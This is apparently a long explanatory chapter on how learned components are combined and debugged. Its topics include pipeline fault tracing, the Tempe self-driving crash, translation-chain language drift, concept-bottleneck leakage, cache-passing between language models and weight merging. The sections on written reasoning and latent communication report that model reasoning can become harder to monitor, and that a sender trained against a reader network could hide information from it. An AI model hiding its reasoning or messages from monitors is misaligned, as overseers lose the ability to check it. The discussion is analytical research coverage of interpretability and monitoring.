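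The method needs components with clearly defined inputs and outputs, as well as messages that people can understand. It also takes more work as systems grow. Kästner and colleagues mention Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combined 18 learned models in the version that researchers examined in 2020. With 18 components, there are 262,143 combinations to correct, compared with seven for the captioner, so engineers would have to choose a few promising ones.

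### Components without specifications

Kästner and colleagues trace the captioner's problems to the lack of specifications. They compare the captioner with a program that prepares tax returns, which also has three components. One computes taxable income from a person's records, another computes the deductions for that income, and the third writes the return.

Suppose a tax return contains the wrong deductions because the first component computed an income of 60,000 when the records support only 50,000. The second component produced the right deductions for an income of 60,000 under the tax rules, so it worked correctly on its input and the fault lies in the first component. An engineer can always tell whether a component worked correctly by checking its output against its input, without considering the other two components.

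Nobody can do this for the captioner's language model, because no rule determines which sentences it should produce from "blender", "on" and "cake", or how far it should discount a word with a score of 0.57. People use machine learning for such tasks, training on examples, because they can't write the rules down.

Repairing an ordinary program can have unwelcome effects too. If two bugs cancel each other out, removing one makes a correct result wrong. But the repair only exposes a bug that was already there, and the specification shows where it is. In the teddy bear's case, there is no similar way to decide whether the language model was at fault for adding a person, because it is supposed to make up plausible sentences from incomplete lists.

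Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications in ordinary software are informal, many cover only part of a program's behaviour, and some aren't written down. Engineers who disagree about a component can still settle what it should do. With a learned component, that often fails because people disagree about the right answer. Even where they agree, as they might about whether a traffic light is red, nobody expects the model to be right every time, and builders judge it by its accuracy on a set of examples.

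The accuracy of a pipeline cannot be worked out from the accuracy of its components without knowing how often one component's mistakes cause errors in later ones, and how often later components recover from them. If each of three components is right on 95% of the inputs it receives in the pipeline, all three are right together at least 85% of the time, because their failures can cover at most 15% of cases. But builders usually test a component on inputs collected for that purpose, not on those it receives in the pipeline. A language model's score on clean word lists does not measure its performance on lists that include objects that aren't there. The 85% figure may also underestimate the pipeline's accuracy, since a later component sometimes recovers from an earlier mistake.

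### When every component works as specified

Components that each meet their specification can still behave unexpectedly together, a problem software engineers have studied since the 1990s under the name *feature interaction*. The standard example comes from telephone systems. When somebody calls a busy line that has both call forwarding and call waiting, the first feature should send the call to another number and the second should signal it to the person already on the phone, but the system can't do both.

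Kästner and colleagues give a simpler example with two plugins, small add-on programs for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code `[:weather:]` in a post with a weather report. The other replaces `:]` with a picture of a smiling face. Each works as its author intended, but the weather code ends in `:]`. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the code into a face, and the weather plugin no longer recognises what is left.

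Once someone notices the problem, always running the weather plugin first is an easy fix. Preventing such problems through better specifications is much harder. If every plugin's specification required the unaltered post as input, no two plugins could run in sequence. If a specification instead allowed for any change another plugin might have made, the plugin's author could promise almost nothing about the result. Somebody therefore has to examine the combinations, and fifty plugins form 1,225 pairs, plus larger groups.

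In the blog example, a copy of the post after each step would quickly reveal the cause. Components that act on the physical world can also interact without exchanging messages. In another example from Kästner and colleagues, a house has separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. The heater warms the air, the fan moves it, and it leaves through an open window. Even a complete log of the messages between the controllers would not record this interaction, so provenance here does not cover every link between the components.

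Designers can prepare for interactions they haven't foreseen. They can keep components apart, as Android does by preventing apps from reading one another's files, or they can decide in advance how to settle conflicts. When a car's cruise control, emergency braking and map give different speeds, its software can always choose the lowest. The chosen speed then never exceeds any of the speeds given, however the components arrived at them.

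The captioner settles such conflicts with a learned reranker. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker could learn to mark down sentences that mention a person, because the language model tends to add people who aren't in the image when the detector's list is inaccurate. This would improve the captions, but it would also fit the reranker to the language model's current faults. If the builders later switched to a language model that mentioned only people who were in the image, the reranker would keep rejecting its correct sentences until someone retrained it.

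### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, got the system's recorded data from Uber and used them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

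The system worked in stages. The first detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The second predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its plan or began to avoid the hazard.

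Two rules in the second stage mattered. It did not use an object's earlier positions whenever the first stage changed the object's class, and it treated any object classed as "other" as standing still. The next table gives slightly shortened records of the woman's approach.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
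| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the system changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the system treated her as travelling along the lane beside the car.

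The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then suppress braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and to rely on the supervising employee to intervene. After that second, the situation still required harder braking than the design allowed, so the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles per hour.

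The records also give a rough estimate of when a correct prediction would have come too late. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could only increase its braking gradually, so it needed roughly 42 metres to stop from about 45 miles per hour. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and so about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have been just early enough, but one at 1.5 seconds would have been too late.

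This is another case of feature interaction. Unsteady classification and forgetting an object's earlier positions each do less harm without the other. Together, they kept the system from tracking a woman's movement as she walked across the road. Investigators could work this out because the system recorded the classes in words and the second stage acted on those same classes.

Uber later reran the scene in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. It kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Uber tested these changes together, whereas Nushi and colleagues changed one component's output at a time. The rerun therefore shows that the combined changes would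 have been enough, but not which of them were necessary.

There were other sufficient corrections. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive employee would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. The employee had been looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Even with an unusually complete technical record, choosing among these corrections required a judgement about what people and companies ought to have done. The record also lacked the mechanistic explanation needed to show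 why the lidar classification kept changing.

### Readable outputs in newer driving systems

Developers of driverless cars now disagree about whether to keep such readable steps. Tesla has moved away from them to an *end-to-end* system, a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company once preferred separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but had found human values very hard to write down as rules. One of his examples, given in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is deciding whether to steer round a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane.

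Elluswamy also objected, in a post reproduced on the personal blog qwagrox, that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Nobody has fully specified what the planner needs to know. A label such as "dog", for example, leaves out whether the dog looks about to run into the road. But giving up the interface makes failures harder to trace. Muñoz, a critic quoted in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, calls finding the source of a fault in an end-to-end system "just short of impossible".

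Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, accepts part of Tesla's argument. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that Waymo trains end to end and whose main parts pass learned vectors to each other. But the system also produces readable objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check planned manoeuvres while the car is driving, to run simulations efficiently, and to provide feedback in training.

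Waymo took a similar middle position the following year. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain, and rejects pure end-to-end systems as black boxes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

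General Motors has chosen a similar design. Pratik Agarwal, its director of onboard autonomy, argues that readable tracks and maps make it clearer which part caused a failure. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) concedes that classical modular systems perform less well in new places and rare situations. Neither company gives figures on how often engineers could locate a fault under each design, and both are defending their own products.

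Readable outputs may also be less useful in these hybrid designs than they were in Tempe. In General Motors' design, the path planner receives the vectors as well as the readable tracks and maps. If an engineer corrects a wrong label and the planned path stays wrong, the same error may have reached the planner through the vectors. If Uber's second stage had received a vector along with each class, the table of classes would not have contained everything that stage acted on.

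The readable outputs can still support a check on the final plan. Waymo has a separate validation layer that compares proposed paths with physical limits and traffic laws and can block those that fail. The independence of such a check depends on where its information comes from. In Waymo's 2025 description, the component that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so a mistake about where a pedestrian is going could affect both the path and the check.

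Some developers add a written explanation to a model's output. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, produces a reasoning trace together with its proposed path. Even if both are sensible, that doesn't establish that the reasoning led to the path. Testing this would require altering the trace and checking whether the path changes, much as Nushi and colleagues altered the captioner's word lists.

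Motional, a driverless-car company, has worked with MIT on a stricter design called CW-Net. Its final decision-making stage acts only on readable concepts such as "Close to Cyclist", so if the car brakes, one of those concepts must have triggered it. An engineer can know what the decision was based on, though not why the network detected a cyclist. But the car can't use any information that the list of concepts leaves out, and Dolgov hopes to avoid that loss by passing vectors.

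## Training joined networks together

Separately trained networks often work badly together. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) chained two small translators, one from French to English and one from English to German. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. On a collection of photo captions, the translators scored 29.39 and 20.12 separately. The chain scored 15.7 in German, because the second translator had to work from the first one's English, including its mistakes.

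Joint training can repair this kind of misfit because it adjusts both networks to improve the final output. If the interface carries vectors, the training program can pass corrections back through it as small changes to the message. This doesn't work directly if the interface carries words, since no small change turns "cat" into "dog". One common solution is *reinforcement learning*, in which the first network tries different messages and the program makes those that led to good results more likely.

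The training signal comes from the end of the chain. It rewards any message that helps the next network produce the right output, whether or not a person can understand it, so nothing keeps the messages in ordinary English, even if they start out that way.

### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how much the English passed between the two translators changes. They first trained the translators separately on translated talks, then tuned them together on 30,000 photographs with French and German captions. They used the photographs' English captions only to measure how good the translators' English remained.

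Let f be a French caption, g the correct German caption, and e the English message that the first translator writes for f. The second translator gives the correct German a probability p_B(g | e), and the first translator's reward is

R = log p_B(g | e).

If the second translator gives the correct German a probability of 1 in 1,000 after one message and 1 in 100 after another, the reward is 2.3 higher for the second message. The second translator trains at the same time to raise the same probability, so each network adapts to the other.

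The next table shows the main results. Scores for jointly tuned translators are averages of three runs.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an added reward for matching the photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with an added reward for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
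| Both, with both added rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| One translator straight from French to German | – | 30.73 |

With only the German reward, the German improved by about 8 points and the English worsened by about 15. Some English messages repeated the same word, and in others words had changed their meaning. For example, one pair of translators used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. For a photograph of a child on a rock, the English message was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", but the German caption was entirely correct.

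Somebody reading the log would know exactly where each word came from but would still misunderstand what had happened. They would probably conclude that the first translator had made a mistake and the second had repaired it. The method that Nushi and colleagues used on the captioner also becomes unreliable. A worker who corrected "punk" to "child" might make the German worse, because the second translator had adapted to the new use of "punk".

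To keep the English readable, Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

R = log p_B(g | e) + β_LM log p_LM(e) + β_G log p_G(i | e).

Here p_LM(e) is the probability that a language model trained on English text gives to the message, and p_G(i | e) measures how well the message identifies the photograph i. The two β values set the weight of each term. The language-model term rewards fluent English, whether or not it matches the meaning of the French. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the translator tuned with this term alone produced a fairly fluent sentence that left out the colour, and the German left it out too. Adding the photograph term restored "black". For anyone inspecting an interface, fluent messages with the wrong content may be worse than obvious nonsense, because the error is not apparent from the message.

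### What a readable interface costs

Keeping the messages readable improved accuracy in this experiment, even though it restricted what the networks could do. The system with both added rewards scored 3.35 points higher in German than the one without them. Letting the English drift had not helped the German much, since tuning only the second translator already brought the German score to 22.37. Tuning the first as well added about 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by 15.

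Lee and colleagues suggest that the added rewards help by narrowing the search for a workable code, but the rewards also supply extra information. The language model behind the best English score was trained on photo captions, and the photographs show what the caption is about. A language model trained on Wikipedia articles raised the German score to 26.88 without any photographs, so a large part of the gain doesn't depend on having captions. The English score recovered less in that case, to 21.63.

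The direct translator scores 2.87 points higher than the best readable system in the table, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone. Unlike the chain, the direct translator doesn't go through English, learns from exact corrections instead of trial and error, and has no limit on the length of an intermediate message. Lee and colleagues had to cap the chain's English messages because they grew too long. A chain of two translators connected by vectors would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

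Lu and colleagues repeated the game with another training method and got similar drift, with German scores rising 11.32 points and English scores falling 10.2. They then compared their own remedy with an older one, which mixes the original human translations back into the training. The older remedy stopped the drift only when those translations were weighted heavily, and German then scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with their own method.

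Their method, *seeded iterated learning*, repeatedly makes a copy of the first translator, tunes the copy to improve the German result, and then trains the original for a limited number of steps to imitate the copy's English. A network that imitates only briefly tends to learn regular patterns but not odd new ones. After most rounds, the original's messages were closer to normal English than the copy's. The German improved by 12.6 points and the English kept its original score. When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation partway through and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German went on improving. Keeping the English readable did not lower the German score here, but it required continued imitation.

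All of these results come from small translators and short captions. They show that a readable interface doesn't have to make a system worse, but not how much it would limit a large system whose components need to exchange things that are hard to put into words.

### Why training on several tasks can prevent drift

In the translation game, the second translator had only one partner, so it could learn that "punk" meant "child" without disrupting communication with other networks. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied what happens when one network has to follow messages from several others that have different tasks.

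They began with a tiny *signalling game*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees the message but not the shape, and pushes a red or blue button. The pair earns a point if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both follow the normal meaning of the words or if both reverse it, so the average reward is

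J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Training moves each probability in the direction that raises J. Leaving out a constant that only affects the speed,

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

Adding these equations gives a proof of when drift occurs. The quantity θ_I + θ_E − 1 grows at a rate equal to itself, so it moves further from zero on whichever side it starts. If the two probabilities initially add up to more than 1, both end at 1 and the words keep their meaning. If they add up to less than 1, both end at 0, and the pair gets a perfect score with "push red" meaning blue. An executor that starts at 0.6 usually understands the words correctly, but if it is trained with an instructor that starts at 0.3, it will end up using the reversed meaning.

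Jacob and colleagues then added a second game with the opposite rule, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each game has its own instructor, but they share the executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors send "push red" for a triangle. Apart from a constant, the equations become

dθ₁/dt = θ_E − ½, dθ₂/dt = −(θ_E − ½), and dθ_E/dt = θ₁ − θ₂.

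Suppose both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. At first, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero, so the two games pull the executor equally in opposite directions, and it stays where it is while the instructors adapt to it. Since the executor pushes the named button more often than not, the first instructor does better by sending "push red" for triangles more often, and the second by sending it less often. This makes θ₁ larger than θ₂, so the executor moves towards 1 as well. The same happens whenever the two instructors start at the same value and the executor starts above 0.5.

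Training on many tasks removes drift only from some starting points. If the first instructor starts at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, their pulls on the executor don't cancel, and the same equations take it from 0.6 down to 0, which is the reversed meaning. An executor that starts below ½ also ends up with the reversed meaning. Training on several tasks therefore stabilises whatever meaning the executor already favours, which is useful only if people gave it that meaning beforehand. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that networks with a single adjustable number are the simplest possible case, and that these networks are built on the assumption that different messages should lead to different actions.

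They therefore also tested the idea in a strategy game where players build and command an army. An instructor network chose from 500 human-written instructions, such as sending an idle peasant to a mine, and an executor network controlled the units. Both first learned from 5,392 games between human pairs and computer opponents, then trained together with a reward for winning. Some executors trained only on the original game, while others trained on three versions with different rules about which units beat which, and each version had its own instructor.

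To measure drift, Jacob and colleagues paired the trained executors with an instructor that had learned only from people. The executor trained on one version of the game won 48.4% of its games, and the one trained on three versions won 60.7%. Part of this difference came from extra practice, since the second executor had played three times as many games in total. When the first got three times as much training, it won 59.2%. The remaining gap of 1.5 points could be chance over 2,000 games. The same comparison with three other instructors, each trained on a different version of the game, gave gaps of 2.4 to 4.2 points, all favoring the executor trained on three versions.

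The units that the executors built also showed drift. "Swordman" was especially likely to change meaning, because spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game and an executor that built them by mistake won more often. Training on three versions reduced such mismatches by about a third.

The components of a general system serve many tasks, which may make an interface between them more stable, as long as the tasks make different demands on it. For example, a translation service with a thousand different clients can't easily develop a private code with one of them. Serving many tasks gives no such protection to components that exchange vectors from the start, because those messages never had a human meaning to preserve.

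### Modules that don't do what their names suggest

Sometimes training doesn't give an interface the meaning its builders intended. *Neural module networks* answer questions by turning a sentence into a small program and running each step with a trained module. To check whether "All the dogs are black" is true of an image, the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The `find` module should mark every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the program compares the two counts. Builders usually train the modules only on whether the final answer is right, so the program can look like an explanation of the answer even when the modules don't do the steps it names.

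In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) had experts mark what each module should output for 536 examples. They scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their outputs matched the experts' answers. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes that another program had drawn on the image.

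| Design | Correct answers | Match with intended outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with `find` and `filter` trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module receiving only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

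The flexible design gave almost as many correct answers as a network without modules, but its intermediate steps were nearly meaningless. In one case, `find` gave senseless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still produced the correct answer, three. `count` received a description of the image's contents as well as the output of `find`, so it could do the finding itself.

The modules for individual words had a similar problem. A language network first turned the sentence into vectors, and each word's vector also carried information about the other words. When a sentence mentioned llamas eating, `find[llamas]` marked no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The module chose the right boxes once Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words from its input. This supports Drexler's point that a system's wiring limits what a component can do, since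 a module can't take over another module's task without receiving the information needed for it.

The most faithful design was 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible one. A second experiment, on questions about written passages, showed no loss. Training some modules directly on their intended outputs improved the match and slightly raised performance, from 65.3 to 65.7. It also helped with new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums, performance on questions about minimums rose from 32.3 to 78.3. For images, the more faithful models generalised no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Even the best match, 0.47, is far below 0.89, so a module named `find` and trained for that job still gets much of its output wrong.

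### Labels that carry extra information

A *concept bottleneck model* is a stricter design. One network turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts c that people have chosen, and a second network predicts the answer y from those scores alone. Motional's driving system CW-Net follows the same idea. People can check whether each score is right, but accurate scores can still carry hidden information, a problem called *leakage*.

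Suppose one network scores birds on concepts such as "red wings", and a second network uses those scores to identify the species. If two equally common species both have red wings, knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help distinguish them. But if the first network gives one species a score of 0.9 and the other 0.8, the second network can use the difference. Someone who reads both scores as "yes" will see no reason for the two different answers.

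*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the yes-or-no labels c give. In the bird example, two species are equally likely given only the label "yes", and the score determines which one it is, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training encourages this leakage because it rewards the first network for any useful information it can fit into the scores. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports leakage even when the first network trains only on the concepts, not on the final task. The scores still reflect many details of the input, and the second network learns to use them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the model predicts the answer well even though the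 true concepts don't help predict it.

Leakage can be measured even when nobody can say what the extra information is. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer, and trains a simple classifier on the least relevant ones first. This classifier should do badly, so if it does much better with the network's scores than with the true values, the scores are leaking information about the answer.

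One remedy is to round every score to yes or no, which limits the message to one bit per concept. But a list of concepts rarely contains everything the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let the second network receive information that bypasses the concepts, and that removing the bypass can make their answers substantially worse. Tesla and Waymo raise the same objection to fixed lists of variables for driving. Builders can extend the list, accept less accuracy, or allow leakage and give up the claim that the labels contain everything the decision depends on.

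### Reasoning written in words

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model uses this text to compute its answer, so the text is an interface between earlier and later parts of one computation. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts the text under the same pressure as the English in the translation game. Steps that lead to correct answers become more likely, whether or not a person can follow them.

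In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and write that such explanations can leave out factors that influenced the answer, and that monitoring them can become less effective under optimisation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This can happen in at least two ways. The words may change meaning, as "punk" did, or the model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Checking that the text is fluent would catch neither change. The translator rewarded for fluent English, for example, still left out the colour of the jacket.

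### Language models that exchange hidden states

Some builders have replaced written messages between language models by having one model pass its *key-value cache* to another. When a model processes a text, each layer computes two vectors for every word or part of a word, a *key* and a *value*, and stores them in this cache. To process a later word, the layer compares it with the stored keys and takes a mixture of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match best.

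In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model take turns as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy reasons by feeding the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, without choosing words. The program then places that copy's cache in front of the next copy's, and only the last copy writes text.

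Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than that of single models and systems that exchange text, across nine tests. Their method also wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer words or word parts and answered 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The gain in speed was more consistent than the gain in accuracy. Averaged over the tests, the chain was 2.8% more accurate than the same arrangement using text.

Other systems send different parts of the hidden state. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models through a trained converter and reports better results than exchanging text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer, which greatly reduces the amount of data the models exchange. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) sends vectors from the last layer and lists the loss of human interpretability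 among its limitations.

Better results don't establish that the models are passing each other useful information. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiving model a cache from a different question. On school mathematics problems, a LatentMAS system built from an 8-billion-weight model answered 93.68% correctly with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of model and test, the effect of the right cache was reliably smaller than the 2.8-point gain that Zou and colleagues had reported. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the receiver was processing the cache.

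The result changed when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the receiver answered every question correctly. With a cache from a sender that had irrelevant facts, it answered 23% to 25% correctly, about what guessing among four names would give. When the cache came from a sender that had another question's facts, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched those facts.

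The same test detected no transfer of private facts through the released version of Cache-to-Cache, and only a little through a system that sends about a third of the layers. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a similar study of LatentMAS, found that content mattered more on harder mathematics. Exchanging caches raised a 4-billion-weight model's score by 15 points, of which 8.33 remained when the cache came from a different question. The other 6.67 depended on having the cache from the right question. Cheng and colleagues report that this part of the study used a single run, so the exact split is uncertain.

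Swapping caches lets an engineer test whether a particular message affected an answer, even if the engineer can't read the message. This recovers some of the traceability lost when networks stop communicating in words, but the engineer still can't correct one fact in the message without changing the rest.

Networks trained to read hidden states may eventually make this possible. Wang and colleagues trained a small network, the reader, to answer questions about hidden states. For one model that reasons in vectors, the reader picked the model's eventual answer from four candidates 76.1% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a reader that received no hidden states. They also used the reader to compare the facts in a cache with the sender's public statement. In an artificial exchange between two language models, this comparison caught 93.1% of substituted messages, with the false-alarm rate set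 at 5%.

The reader needs a list of possible answers in advance, and finding a fact in a message doesn't prove that the receiver uses it. The reader also can't detect every difference between messages, because Wang and colleagues keep it small by averaging groups of vectors and compressing the result to 512 numbers. If somebody adds an amount to one vector in a group and subtracts it from another, the reader's input stays the same, although the receiving model may behave differently. Ordinary messages may rarely differ in this way. But if builders trained the sender on the reader's output as well as on the task, the reward could favour messages that hide information in those differences.

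## Merging weights and routing among experts inside one model

When separate networks pass vectors to each other, an engineer can swap those vectors even without being able to read them. Merging removes this option because it combines the networks into a single network the same size as each original, so no vectors pass between them.

### Adding up what specialists have learned

Merging usually starts from several copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the shared starting weights θ₀ from the weights θᵢ of each specialist. The difference is a *task vector*, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which lists how far training moved each weight. The merged model has the weights

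θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ),

where the builders choose the scale λ by trying several values on examples they kept out of training. With λ = 1/k, the formula gives the plain average of the specialists. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses a more general version, with a separate scale for each vector.

For example, a model with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start at (1, 1). Specialist A has to output 3 for the input (1, 0), so training raises its first weight to 3 and τ_A = (2, 0). Specialist B has to output 4 for the input (0, 1), so τ_B = (0, 3). With λ = 1, the merged weights are (3, 4), and the merged model gives both correct answers. The merge works because each vector changes only a weight that the other task multiplies by zero.

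Specialist C has to output 0 for the input (1, 1). Suppose training lowers its first weight to −1, so τ_C = (−2, 0). Adding τ_A and τ_C gives zero, so the merged model is identical to the starting model. It outputs 1 where A had learned to output 3, and 2 where C had learned to output 0. The two tasks are compatible, since the weights (3, −3) would do both. Training on both sets of examples could find those weights, but scaling and adding τ_A and τ_C can't produce them, because both vectors change only the first weight.

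Cancellation this complete is unusual in large networks. Ilharco and colleagues merged specialised versions of the image classifier CLIP, trained on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs and satellite images. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, like τ_A and τ_B. They also trained a small language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic texts it wrote from 4.8% to 0.8%.

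Vectors at right angles can still interfere, however. If C had instead lowered its second weight to −1, its vector would be (0, −2), at a right angle to τ_A. The merged weights would be (3, −1), which still give 3 for A's input but give 2 for C's, because A's vector also changes the output on C's input. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) concluded in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that merging depends on *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task.

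Merging can fail badly when the specialists' weights have moved far apart. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged language models with 7 billion weights that they had trained for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The merge scored an average of 36.9 over seven kinds of test, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. When the specialists had also had an extra stage of training on large specialised datasets, the merge scored only 6.5. Merging can also lose safety properties. A model trained for safety scored 94.6 on safety tests, but the two merges, each of which included a specialist trained for safety, scored 78.5 and 9.1.

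### What can still be traced in a merged model

When the weight changes from models A and B are added together, the sum doesn't show how much each contributed. If a weight is 5 higher than it was at the start, A may have contributed 2 and B 3, or A 6 and B −1. Every answer also uses the combined weights, so A and B produce no separate outputs to record.

Merging makes fault attribution much less precise. Nushi and colleagues could correct the outputs of the captioner's individual components, but a merged model has no separate parent outputs to correct. Builders who kept the task vectors can leave one out, rebuild the model and check whether the failure disappears. If it does, they have identified a parent to exclude, but excluding it may also remove a skill the model needs.

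Merging does not preserve bounds on behaviour either. On the input (1, 1), specialist A outputs 4 and specialist B outputs 5, but their merge outputs 7, which exceeds the bound of 5 that both specialists meet. Mechanistic explanation is the one area where merging may lose little, because nobody could explain how most of the parent models worked before they were merged.

A *linearised* network is an exception. Its builders replace the network f with an approximation in which the output changes in proportion to each weight:

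f(x, θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x, θ₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output would change per small increase in each weight. If τ is a sum of task vectors, the change in the output is a sum too, with one term for each parent. Anyone with the vectors can then calculate how much each parent contributed to any answer. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues linearised their models for another reason, namely that it increased weight disentanglement and improved the merges. Ordinary networks sometimes come close to this. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), if a property called cross-task linearity holds, the internal features of a merged model are approximately the sum of the features of models with one task vector each.

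### Recovering the parents

A merged model doesn't contain a list of the models it was made from, and its publishers often don't provide one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, have no documented parentage, and that nobody verifies the records that do exist.

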